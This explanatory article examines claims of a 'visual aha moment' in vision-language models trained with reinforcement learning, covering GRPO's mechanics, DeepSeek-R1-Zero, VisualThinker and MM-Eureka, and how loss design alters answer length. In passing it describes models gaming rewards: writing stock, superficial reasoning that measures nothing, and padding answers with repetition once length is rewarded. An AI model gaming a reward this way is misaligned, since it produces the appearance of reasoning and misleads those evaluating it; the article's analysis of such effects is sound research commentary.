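# Do longer outputs under reinforcement learning signal deeper reasoning in vision-language models? The "visual aha moment" claims

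## What is an "aha moment", and why did researchers look for one in models that see?

In research on language models, an "aha moment" is the appearance of reflection during reinforcement learning. The model begins to recheck and revise its earlier steps in writing, and to express doubt about them, without having been trained on examples of this. The term comes from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which used it in January 2025 to describe a text-only model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. During training, that model's answers also became much longer and were more often correct. Soon afterwards, teams working on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, reported the same signs and took them as evidence of deeper reasoning.

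### How a vision-language model answers a question

Most open VLMs combine an image encoder, a connector and a language model. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical and widely used example from Alibaba. The image encoder cuts the picture into patches 14 pixels wide and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The connector joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches and uses a small neural network to turn them into one vector, the same size as the language model's word vectors. An image 560 pixels square gives 1,600 patches, and so 400 of these combined vectors, or "visual tokens". *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that they enter the language model's context just as word vectors do.

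The language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It bases each new token on the visual tokens, the question and what it has written so far. A mechanism called attention sets how much weight each of these gets.

The image encoder runs once, before the first word of the answer. So when a model writes "let me look at the image again", it gets no new information from the picture unless the system includes a tool for cropping or zooming. The visual tokens are still in the context. The model may weigh them more heavily over the next few words or continue mostly from its own text, and a reader can't tell which from the sentence alone.

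Newer models keep this structure. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three parts, plus a route that feeds visual information from several layers of the encoder into the language model. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), the later Qwen3.5 learned from mixed text, images and video from the start, but it also inserts visual tokens into the text.

### What the training rewards

A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to continue text from a very large collection. An instruct model is a base model trained further to follow instructions. This usually includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce written example answers. Researchers call SFT a cold start when it prepares a model for reinforcement learning.

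DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples (a "cold start"), hypothesizing that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could find for itself. The better-known DeepSeek-R1 did have a cold start, with thousands of examples, some of which DeepSeek had produced by prompting models for answers with reflection and verification. Only R1-Zero can therefore be evidence of reflection that nobody taught by example.

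The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For example, a geometry question might show a triangle with angles of 40° and 75° marked and ask for the third angle. The model writes eight answers, which differ because each token involves a random draw. A short program extracts the final result from each answer and compares it with the stored solution, 65°. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) used this method on a VLM with 2 billion parameters. They gave one point for a correct result and one for correct format, meaning that the reasoning and the final answer each sit inside their own markers.

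The program does not grade the reasoning, so the model earns the same reward whether it subtracts both angles from 180° or guesses 65° from the look of the drawing.

To turn rewards into a training signal, DeepSeek and most of the vision teams used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores each answer against the others to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

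Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and $A_i$ is the answer's "advantage". If three of the eight answers are right and all eight have the correct format, the rewards are three 2s and five 1s, with a mean of 1.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.484. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.375 / 0.484, or about −0.77. The format point doesn't affect the advantages, because every answer earned it.

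If only one of the eight answers had been right, it would have scored about +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method, since dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers get the same reward. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the question provides no learning signal.

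Training then makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable. All the tokens in an answer share one advantage, so if a right answer contains "wait, let me check", training reinforces that phrase with the same weight as the arithmetic, whether or not the check helped. Over many questions, a phrase becomes more probable roughly when it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones, even if it isn't the reason they are right.

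Two further terms keep the updates in bounds. In DeepSeek's version, the quantity to maximize for each answer is

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of the answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clipping removes any gain from pushing that ratio far from 1 in a single update. The last term is the KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference copy, normally its own starting point. DeepSeek set $\beta$ at 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, which left a great deal of room for change. Zhou and colleagues used 0.04. The original formula in *DeepSeekMath* also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, a detail with consequences of its own for length.

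### What DeepSeek reported

R1-Zero is a very large model, with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek tracked its progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the January report, reports that the model's average share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 71.0% over training, while its answers to the training questions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek called this length "thinking time" and wrote that the growth was "not the result of external adjustments".

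In the reviewed version, published in *Nature* in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a higher final score, 77.9%, and still attribute the growth to "intrinsic adaptation". But their methods section shows that at least one of the most visible rises in the curve followed a change they made. They raised the cap on answers from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and they state that length and accuracy both jumped at that step as a result.

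The famous passage comes from an intermediate version of the model. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}} = x$ for $a > 1$. The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and reaches a fourth-degree equation. Then it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It introduces a step-by-step re-evaluation, copies out the original equation and squares both sides, reaching a line equivalent to one it already had. The printed excerpt stops there. The model starts over in a strikingly human tone, but it identifies no error in the excerpt, and its second attempt does not yet differ from the first.

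One passage is weak evidence about a whole training run, and DeepSeek later added a count of reflective words. Three people listed ten such words ("wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check"). According to the supplement to the *Nature* article, the count rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

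The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the plot's vertical axis runs to 14,000 and so appears to show totals, not a rate per thousand tokens. Answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands over the same period, and longer text contains more of most words, including "but" and "however". The total could therefore rise sevenfold without the model reflecting more often per token. Answer length is a less likely explanation for the rise in "wait", which went from almost no use to frequent use. But the spikes in "wait" fall close to the step at which the cap doubled, and the curves alone don't show whether the higher cap caused them.

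The meaning of the term shifted too. In January the aha moment was the point at which the model "learns to allocate more thinking time" by re-evaluating its approach. The *Nature* article identifies it by a sudden increase in the use of the word "wait". Elizabeth Gibney reports in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that DeepSeek reduced the anthropomorphizing in its descriptions after comments from reviewers. By contrast, *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of text models, defines the moment as more thinking steps together with reflection in an anthropomorphic voice. It also mentions a replication in which a model corrected itself without that voice.

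According to the supplement, DeepSeek had first tried the same approach on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters. Their answers also grew longer, but they tended to repeat themselves and made no meaningful gains on AIME. Size doesn't fully explain this, because a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics did improve under reinforcement learning, reaching 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for its instruct version. Still, most research on VLMs uses open models of 2 to 38 billion parameters, so much of it is closer in size to DeepSeek's failed attempts than to R1-Zero.

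### Why length came to stand for thinking

It is reasonable to connect length with reasoning. Each token requires another pass through the network, so a longer answer uses more computation, and intermediate results stay in the context where later steps can use them. OpenAI's o1 models had already improved in 2024 by writing longer chains of reasoning before answering.

According to DeepSeek's supplement, R1 solved 61.8% of 366 competition problems from 2024 with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without such training, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. These figures seem to fit the idea that longer reasoning helps, but the two systems differ in far more than length. Within R1's results, very long answers tend to come on questions it is likely to get wrong. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easiest problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, with difficulty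 measured by how rarely R1 succeeds. Guo and colleagues also list "overthinking" on simple questions among the model's limitations.

None of this slowed the spread of the idea. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Gibney that R1 might have inspired almost all the work on reinforcement learning in language models up to that point in 2025. For models that see, the two signs became something like a test of whether a replication was genuine. Zhou and colleagues write that it is "questionable" whether a multimodal replication without an aha moment and growing length counts as a valid implementation of the R1 approach. By that standard, a model that became more accurate while writing less might not count as a successful replication.

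Five benchmarks recur in this work:

- CV-Bench has 2,638 questions, adapted from standard vision datasets, on spatial relations, counting, depth and distance.
- MathVista is a broad mixture of mathematical questions about charts, diagrams, photographs and other images.
- MathVision takes its illustrated problems from mathematics competitions.
- MathVerse presents each problem in several versions that move information from the text into the diagram, to test whether a model reads the diagram.
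- GeoQA consists of multiple-choice geometry problems with diagrams, from Chinese school examinations.

Unlike the other benchmarks, CV-Bench has many questions that depend on correctly seeing which of two objects is nearer, and it is unclear what lengthy reasoning would add.

### Five claims that need separate evidence

"The model had an aha moment" can mean several things, and the reports often run them together:

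1. Answers get longer during training. Counting tokens settles this.
2. Reflection appears. This requires a way to recognize reflection, and also a look at the model before training, in case it was there already.
3. Length and reflection go with accuracy. They may rise together over a training run, or the longer and more reflective answers to a given question may be right more often. The second pattern is more informative, since a training run changes many things at once.
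4. Length and reflection cause the accuracy. To show this, someone has to add or remove them while leaving the rest of the model alone.
5. The model looks again. This one applies only to images: when the text announces another look at the picture, the visual tokens have a renewed influence on what follows.

DeepSeek's evidence for R1-Zero bears on the first three, though for accuracy it consists mainly of curves that rise together over one run. Guo and colleagues nonetheless make causal claims, writing that longer thinking time helps sophisticated behaviours develop and that these behaviours substantially boost performance. Their work has no counterpart to the claim about looking again, because R1-Zero was not given images. A text model rechecking its algebra has the whole problem available as text, but a VLM that rereads only its own description of a diagram can find the description consistent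 and still be wrong about which angle was 40°.

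## What did the first reports of a visual aha moment find?

The first attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's result in vision-language models appeared within weeks, most of them as code repositories with a page of notes. Scores improved in these attempts, but answers did not get longer. Two papers in March 2025 then reported that length, accuracy and reflection all grew, as in DeepSeek's result, and they made the "visual aha moment" a research topic.

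### Three early replications

Deep-Agent's *R1-V* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a repository opened on 2 February 2025, invited readers to "witness the aha moment of VLM" for less than three dollars. Chen, Li and colleagues applied GRPO to Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a model with 2 billion parameters. After 100 steps, its score on SuperCLEVR, a test of counting objects in computer-generated scenes, had risen from 48.0% to 82.5%.

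In their longer account of the project, Chen, Li and colleagues emphasize generalization rather than length. Reinforcement learning did better than SFT on questions unlike those in training, though SFT sometimes did better on similar ones. A month later, Zhou and colleagues compared the early replications and listed R1-V as having no aha moment and falling length, so its gain of more than 34 points came with shorter answers. But counting a few objects probably requires little written reasoning, and the result can't be generalized to harder problems.

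EvolvingLMMs-Lab's *open-r1-multimodal* (2025) covers mathematics. The group trained the 2B and 7B instruct versions of Qwen2-VL on 8,000 problems and noticed that the models quickly collected the reward for format but not the one for accuracy, which it called "not a good sign". It also ran a comparison that most later papers left out, scoring the untrained models both with and without written reasoning:

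| Model and benchmark | Untrained, direct answer | Untrained, written reasoning | After GRPO, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, MMMU | 39.7 | 31.2 | 35.22 |
| 7B, MMMU | 50.8 | 41.9 | 49.4 |
| 2B, MathVista | 51.6 | 48.6 | 49.4 |
| 7B, MathVista | 57.1 | 60.9 | 60.6 |

MMMU is a benchmark of college-level questions with images. In three of the four rows, the untrained model scored lower when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, and training recovered only part of the loss. In the fourth row, reasoning helped, but training added no further gain. EvolvingLMMs-Lab concluded only that GRPO seemed to improve how the models handled the reasoning format. Zhou and colleagues list this project too as having no aha moment and falling output length.

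R1-Multimodal-Journey did report an aha moment, with a good example. FanqingM's repository, later renamed *MM-Eureka-V0*, shows a model's answer to a question about a point on the unit circle, at an angle in the second quadrant whose cosine is −3/5. The model uses −3 as the horizontal coordinate, although the radius is 1, and calculates the height as $\sqrt{1-9} = \sqrt{-8}$. It writes that a complex number means there was a mistake somewhere. It then switches to the identity $\cos^2\alpha + \sin^2\alpha = 1$, gets a sine of 4/5 and gives the correct coordinates, (−3/5, 4/5).

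The model's diagnosis is vague and omits the actual error, which was mixing a side of length 3 with a radius of 1. Still, its output flags an impossible result, switches methods and reaches the right answer, none of which appears in the excerpt DeepSeek printed.

The example is weak evidence for an effect of reinforcement learning because it appeared within the first ten steps of training, in an instruct model with 3 billion parameters. Ten steps leave little time to learn a new habit, so the model could probably already make such corrections. The correction is also purely algebraic and doesn't depend on a second look at a figure.

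In this project, FanqingM tried several datasets but could not reproduce the growth in output length that others had seen in text models, although scores still improved. The proposed explanation was that good multimodal reasoning data is scarce, and that on a simple geometry dataset such as Geo170K, a model overfits before there is any reason for its answers to get longer. Two of the project's three core contributors, Lingxiao Du and Fanqing Meng, went on to lead MM-Eureka.

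### VisualThinker-R1-Zero

Zhou and colleagues suspected that the starting model was responsible, because all three projects had begun with instruct models, whereas DeepSeek had begun R1-Zero with a base model. They therefore started with the base version of Qwen2-VL-2B and named the trained model VisualThinker-R1-Zero.

The training questions came from SAT, a set of 218,000 question-answer pairs about photo-realistic scenes rendered by a physics engine. Zhou and colleagues used the part about still images, which covers spatial relations, relative depth and counting. Training ran for 1,500 steps, with eight sampled answers to each question and a cap of 700 tokens per answer. They call a generous cap "a must" for seeing length grow at all. The prompt told the model to think before answering, then started its answer with "Let me solve this step by step" and the marker that opens the reasoning.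 Zhou and colleagues neither told the model to express doubt or write at length nor rewarded it for doing so.

Answers got shorter at first because training quickly stopped the base model's tendency to produce HTML code. After that, they lengthened steadily, and accuracy on CV-Bench also rose. Zhou and colleagues report that reflection then emerged, "followed by a consistent positive correlation between response length and benchmark accuracy".

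The lengths in that correlation come from answers to SAT training questions and the accuracy comes from CV-Bench, so the curves don't show whether longer answers to the same questions are more accurate.

Zhou and colleagues present one passage as their multimodal aha moment. The model's output concludes that a dark brown wooden bed is not above a doorway, then continues, "But wait! I can think of something else." The paper's excerpt ends after that sentence with another marker that opens a stretch of reasoning. The research group's download page for the model, TurningPoint's *VisualThinker-R1-Zero*, also includes the next line, which suggests that the bed may be "higher than above the doorway, but slightly lower than above the doorway".

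A bed cannot be in this position. TurningPoint presents the passage as an emergent ability to "rethink and correct its mistakes", but the model's first conclusion may well have been right, and its second thought contradicts itself. The passage does show reflection, since the model expressed doubt about its own conclusion unprompted, but it fails as an example of correction.

### Where the 28 points came from

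The headline result is an accuracy of 59.47% on CV-Bench, against 31.38% for the base model and 57.84% for the same base model after SFT on SAT. In a blog post about the work, Zhou, Li and colleagues wrote that "longer reasoning can greatly benefit visual-centric tasks". The breakdown by type of question, all from their paper, makes that hard to accept as it stands:

| Model | Total | Counting | Relation | Depth | Distance |
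|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 31.38 | 54.69 | 22.46 | 0.16 | 31.66 |
| Base + SFT | 57.84 | 60.02 | 68.92 | 55.00 | 45.83 |
| Base + GRPO (VisualThinker) | 59.47 | 59.64 | 66.76 | 54.16 | 56.66 |
| Instruct | 55.64 | 45.43 | 68.92 | 58.66 | 51.66 |
| Instruct + GRPO | 66.03 | 69.54 | 61.84 | 66.50 | 65.50 |

The base model scored 0.16% on depth questions, or about one correct answer in 600. These questions ask which of two objects is nearer the camera, so guessing would get about half of them right. Poor perception or poor reasoning can't explain a score that far below chance. The model must have been failing to give answers that the scoring would accept, which is consistent with the HTML code it was writing at the start of training.

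The results are similar on VSR, a set of true-or-false statements about where things are in photographs. The base model scored 0.0%, although a model that always answered "true" would score about 50%.

Relation and distance questions in CV-Bench also offer two options. A model that counted as well as the base model and guessed on everything else would score about 51% overall. Learning to name one of the given options could therefore account for about 20 of the 28 points gained, without any improvement in reasoning or vision. On two of the three question types with two options, VisualThinker is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, with 54.16% on depth and 56.66% on distance.

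SFT is the fairer comparison, because it also teaches a model how to answer. VisualThinker beat the SFT model by 1.63 points, or about 43 of 2,638 questions. The whole lead comes from distance questions, on which VisualThinker was almost 11 points ahead. The SFT model did slightly better on counting, relations and depth.

The distance result is the strongest support in the table for Zhou and colleagues' claim. They list relations, depth and counting as the subjects of the training questions, but not distance. Reinforcement learning may therefore have generalized to a new kind of question where SFT did not, much as Chen and colleagues found with R1-V. But better generalization need not come from longer reasoning, since R1-V generalized while its answers got shorter.

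Results on two other benchmarks also favor VisualThinker, but less clearly. On VSR, VisualThinker scored 62.32% and the SFT model 35.80%. The SFT model's score is again below chance, so many of its answers were probably marked wrong for their format. On spatial questions the team took from BLINK, a set of visual tests, the averages were nearly equal, at 53.18% for VisualThinker and 52.43% for the SFT model. VisualThinker was better on spatial relations and worse on relative depth, where its score of 50.80% was about chance.

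### Short answers that scored higher

Zhou and colleagues also applied GRPO to the instruct version of the same model and reported the result as a failure. Accuracy rose from 55.64% to 66.03%, but response length dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. In their example, the model is asked whether a box or a desk is closer to the camera. It writes that it will measure the distance from the camera to each object, then answers "box" without measuring anything. The same sentence would fit any question of this type.

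Zhou and colleagues call such reasoning "trivial" and "superficial", which is a fair description of the text. Yet this model beat VisualThinker by more than six points. According to the caption of the results table, the instruct model did even better when prompted to give only the answer. Their most accurate models therefore wrote almost no reasoning on the benchmark they chose to show the value of longer visual reasoning.

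They then tried to find out which part of the model was improving. If training mostly sharpened the image encoder, freezing the encoder (keeping its weights fixed) might push the language model to reason more. Freezing the language model, on the other hand, should leave the score about where full training put it. Neither guess held up:

| GRPO on the instruct model | Total on CV-Bench |
|---|---|
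| All parts trained | 63.57 |
| Vision encoder frozen | 68.34 |
| Language model frozen | 65.35 |

Both frozen versions beat full training, and all three kept writing short, trivial answers. In the last row, the weights of the language model, which writes the reasoning, were fixed, yet the score still rose by nearly 10 points over the untrained instruct model. That gain has to come from changes in what the language model receives from the image side. On these questions, a good part of what reinforcement learning improves may therefore be perception, or the way the model passes on what it perceives, and written reasoning is a poor measure of either.

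The paper reports two totals for what appears to be the same experiment, GRPO on the whole instruct model. One table gives 66.03% and the other 63.57%, and the paper does not explain the difference. If two runs of one method can differ by about 2.5 points, VisualThinker's 1.63-point lead over SFT is too small to be reliable evidence of an advantage.

None of this refutes the claim about the base model. The instruct model had far more training and started from a higher score, so we can't infer from its success with short answers what longer answers did for VisualThinker. A simple test would be to train the base model twice, once with reasoning and once with the answer alone, and compare the results. Zhou and colleagues made that comparison only for the instruct model, which did better with the answer alone.

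### Paying for length

The instruct model did not write longer answers on its own, so Zhou and colleagues added a reward of 0.001 for each generated token to the rewards for accuracy and format.

GRPO can magnify this bonus, even though it is small next to the full point for a correct answer. Suppose all eight answers to a question are right. Without the bonus, the question would have no effect on training. With it, the rewards differ only by length, and dividing by their standard deviation scales up the difference, however small it is. If seven answers run to 100 tokens and one to 200, the long one gets an advantage of about +2.65, the same as a lone right answer would get among seven wrong ones. The same happens when all eight are wrong, so on very easy and very hard questions the model is trained only on length.

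The model's average output length grew substantially, while its accuracy on CV-Bench stayed roughly flat. When asked where a giraffe was in relation to a person, the model noted that the giraffe was in the foreground and the person was behind it, which should have been enough to answer the question. It then added that the person was not directly above the giraffe, not directly below it, and so on, repeating itself until it hit the token limit.

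Zhou and colleagues conclude that forcing answers to be long does not produce the reasoning seen in DeepSeek-R1. The trial supports that conclusion and rules out the idea that any extra tokens would help. It is much weaker evidence on whether useful extra reasoning would help, because the bonus rewarded a repeated sentence as much as a new deduction.

### The case for the aha moment

The trial can even support Zhou and colleagues' argument. If rewarding length produces longer outputs with no benefit, then length that grows without such a reward looks more meaningful. VisualThinker was never rewarded for length. Its outputs grew longer while its accuracy was rising, after the HTML had disappeared, and it started from a model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Zhou and colleagues think this starting point is "the key to TRUE 'aha moment' in multimodal reasoning", and the instruct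 models they trained with the same algorithm never showed such a moment. They label the report a work in progress and add that their failures with instruct models don't prove such models can't learn to reason.

This is a reasonable argument for investigating growth in answer length that training didn't directly reward. But it assumes that answers grow under GRPO only when the extra text is useful. If training can lengthen answers for other reasons, growth without a length bonus is much weaker evidence of deeper reasoning. The only passage of reflection shown also counts against the argument, because the extra thinking made the answer worse.

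*VisualThinker*, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), keeps the claim and has "First ever R1-Zero's Aha Moment" in its title. It also reports a new, higher score of 70.58% on CV-Bench, which the model reached after training on a small amount of cold-start data before reinforcement learning. That is above the score of GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI.

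This score is higher than that of every short-answer model in the original paper, though only about two points above the best one, which gives some support to the view that reasoning helps on spatial questions. But the 11-point improvement came from adding examples, and reflection after a cold start doesn't count as an aha moment in the original sense, so the score for the aha moment itself is still 59.47%.

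The later abstract adds that the instruct models' reasoning is "low-diversity" as well as trivial. Low diversity matters because if all eight answers to a question contain the same stock sentence, GRPO has nothing longer or more careful to select.

### MM-Eureka

The other March report came from Shanghai and used larger models and harder questions. In the first version of *MM-EUREKA*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2025) trained an instruct model with 8 billion parameters and a pretrained model with 38 billion, both from the InternVL2.5 family, on mathematical problems with images. In both runs, the accuracy reward and the length of the answers rose together. Meng and Du had failed to get this result a month earlier in R1-Multimodal-Journey.

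This result also conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' conclusion. Here, an instruct model showed the pattern, and a run that started from the pretrained 8B model failed. Starting from a base model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for outputs to grow longer. The two teams used different model families, sizes and tasks, any of which might explain the disagreement. For example, easy spatial questions may give a model less to write about than school mathematics does.

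Meng and colleagues were also more specific about the visual part. Their examples include the phrase "Upon closer inspection", where the model seems to go back to the picture, whereas "But wait!" can introduce a doubt about anything. The words alone can't show whether the model really looks again, but if it does, it would be correcting a mistake in how it saw the picture.

The evidence for the aha moment, however, is a few answers that the team picked out. They show that the trained model sometimes writes this way. To credit training with it, we would want to know how often the phrase appeared before and after training, and whether answers containing it were right more often than the others. The reward and length curves don't show this, since they would look the same if reflection had no part in the improvement.

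In April, Meng and colleagues changed the subtitle of *MM-Eureka* from *Exploring Visual Aha Moment with Rule-based Large-scale Reinforcement Learning* to *Exploring the Frontiers of Multimodal Reasoning with Rule-based Reinforcement Learning*. They also replaced InternVL2.5 with the 7B and 32B instruct models of Qwen2.5-VL. ModalMinds' post about the new models, *MM-EUREKA*, describes the switch as one of several improvements to architecture, algorithms and data.

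The April version no longer has "aha moment" in its title, but a caption still claims that the model had one like DeepSeek-R1's, so the new title is not a retraction. The paper's argument, however, no longer relies on that claim.

Meng and colleagues found stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can improve more than the form of a model's answers. They trained on 15,616 fill-in-the-blank mathematics problems and tested on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 each in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's mathematics score from 58.4% to 71.2% and its physics score from 45.4% to 56.2%. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same training problems raised them only to 59.2% and 46.0%. Unlike the base model in the VisualThinker experiments, this model could already answer in an acceptable form, and its training set contained no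 physics, so the gain of almost 11 points in physics is hard to explain by form alone. The 7B model did not improve on OlympiadBench, a collection of very hard competition problems, where its score went from 20.2% to 20.1%.

Meng and colleagues also sampled eight answers to each mathematics question from the 32B model before and after training, and counted the correct ones. On questions the original model had answered correctly at least once, the trained model was correct much more often. The number of questions with no correct answer in eight hardly changed. The researchers infer that models have difficulty acquiring new knowledge through reinforcement learning, and that training mostly makes a model more likely to produce correct answers it could already produce.

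They interpret this as better reasoning with the same knowledge. That is possible, but a model that had only become more consistent would give similar counts. Either would be a more modest change than discovering a new way to think during training.

The examples also changed. One of the April examples is a physics problem about the force between two blocks at the instant one is placed on top of the other, which rests on a vertical spring. The untrained model answers 40 newtons, the full weight of the upper block. The trained model works out that both blocks begin to accelerate downwards, applies Newton's second law and gets the correct answer, 24 newtons. Meng and colleagues point to this added step of physics as the improvement, and it involves no second look at the picture.

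## Why do answers grow or shrink during training?

Reinforcement learning can change the length of a model's answers without changing how well the model reasons. The loss formula, the KL penalty, the choice of questions, the length cap and the random seed all affect answer length. Growth is evidence of deeper reasoning only to the extent that these factors can't explain it.

### Dividing by length

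The GRPO formula averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over the answers in the group. An answer of $n$ tokens therefore contributes

$$\frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n}{n}$$

where $a_t$ is the clipped advantage term for token $t$. Every answer has the same weight in the average, so a long answer spreads its weight thinly. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one runs to 100 tokens and the other to 1,000. Each token of the short answer gets −0.01 and each token of the long one −0.001. Training makes both answers less probable, but it pushes ten times less hard on each token of the long one, so long wrong answers tend to outlast short ones. For right answers the sign flips. With an advantage of +1, the tokens of the short answer get +0.01 and those of the long one +0.001, so training reinforces short right answers more.

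Liu, Chen and colleagues (*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, 2025) identified this bias and argued that it may account for part of the growth DeepSeek saw in R1-Zero. Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. It also no longer divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

They trained a text-only base model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Under both, answers got longer while the reward was rising. When the reward levelled off, answers kept growing under GRPO, but Dr. GRPO limited their length. They emphasize that wrong answers on benchmarks were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, as expected from the argument, and accuracy did not suffer. There is no reason to expect right answers to shrink, because the correction should remove a pressure to keep them short.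 Since Dr. GRPO changes two terms at once, the comparison can't show how much of the effect comes from the length term alone.

Other work on text models suggests the same. *R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the length of right and wrong answers separately on school arithmetic. Between an early checkpoint and late GRPO training, wrong answers grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while right ones stayed at 212. The test had only 100 questions, and such models get most of them right, so the averages for wrong answers probably come from 20 answers or fewer. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler form of training produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used right answers alone.

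Choosing a different algorithm doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. The formula for PPO, the older method GRPO is based on, doesn't divide by length. But Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five do. Meng and colleagues built their training code for MM-Eureka on one of these, OpenRLHF. The first version of MM-Eureka used the RLOO algorithm, which compares each answer with the average of the others, but its loss may well have had the same bias.

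*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the stronger claim that minimizing the loss is the main cause of the growth in answer length. Its evidence is a PPO run on four olympiad problems, in which the loss fell as answers got longer. This correlation is weak evidence because, when most answers are wrong, dividing by length automatically makes the loss smaller for longer answers. The loss would therefore fall as answers got longer, whatever was causing the growth.

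There is also reason to think the bias is often small. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, consider its effect on GRPO "not very significant", because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. Advantages within a group do sum to zero. If one answer in eight is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven wrong answers get −0.38 each. If right and wrong answers had the same spread of lengths, the pressures towards longer and shorter answers would cancel on average, so the bias matters mainly when something upsets that balance.

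### The same model with a different loss

Liu, Yin and colleagues at Meituan ran the most direct test of how the loss affects answer length in a VLM. They trained the 7B instruct model of Qwen2.5-VL on ViRL39K, a set of science and chart questions with images, and changed only the loss. Answers got longer with GRPO and steadily shorter with GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), a variant of GRPO.

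GSPO computes one probability ratio for the whole answer. When that ratio moves too far, clipping removes the entire answer from the update instead of a few tokens. According to Liu, Yin and colleagues, this removes more wrong answers than right ones at the usual settings. Right answers then dominate the update, and dividing each answer's loss by its length favors the shorter right answers. The researchers' method, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the division.

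They also repeated the GSPO and LUSPO runs with a second dataset added, DAPO-MATH-17K, which consists of harder text-only mathematics problems. (Each got a blank image so that the VLM could train on it.)

| Loss | Training data | Length during training | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | – | 39.2 |
| GRPO | ViRL39K | Grew | 44.0 |
| GSPO | ViRL39K | Fell sharply | 43.6 |
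| GSPO | ViRL39K and DAPO-MATH-17K | Grew | 43.6 |
| LUSPO | ViRL39K | Stayed long | 45.6 |
| LUSPO | ViRL39K and DAPO-MATH-17K | Longer than with GSPO | 45.9 |

GRPO and GSPO changed answer length in opposite directions, and their final accuracy differed by 0.4 points. The two GSPO runs also had opposite length trends, and their average accuracy was identical. So in this model, most of the accuracy gain didn't depend on whether answers grew or shrank.

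Liu, Yin and colleagues instead treat faster growth in answer length as a sign of "enhanced model capability" and argue that longer answers give the model more room to explore. LUSPO's higher average gives this some support. But nearly four-fifths of its lead over GRPO on ViRL39K comes from one benchmark, LogicVista, and LUSPO did worse than GRPO on two of the other five.

Dr. GRPO and LUSPO both remove the division by length, yet Dr. GRPO restrained the growth of answers and LUSPO promoted it. This makes sense if the effect of the division depends on which answers dominate the update. So knowing whether a run divides by length isn't enough to predict whether its answers will grow or shrink.

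### The KL penalty and the choice of questions

If the starting model writes short answers, a strong KL penalty should make it harder for long ones to develop.

In the first version of MM-Eureka, Meng and colleagues found that answers grew without the penalty and got shorter when its coefficient was 0.01. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) reports a similar effect in a text model trained to translate, whose answers dipped and then trended upwards without the penalty. Most of the improvement in translation came in the first 400 steps, before the substantial growth, so the extra length can't have caused that improvement.

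A penalty that only holds the model near its starting point explains a lack of growth better than it explains shrinking. But the formula in *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models* (Ma, Chern and colleagues, 2025) includes two ways to apply the penalty. The first adds it to the loss, averaged over tokens. The second subtracts it from the reward at every token, so longer answers accumulate a larger penalty. Suppose the model departs from its starting point by an average of 0.05 per token and the coefficient is 0.01. An answer of 200 tokens then loses 0.1 points and one of 1,000 tokens loses 0.5, which is half the reward for being correct. This second form could shorten answers directly, but Ma and colleagues used only the first.

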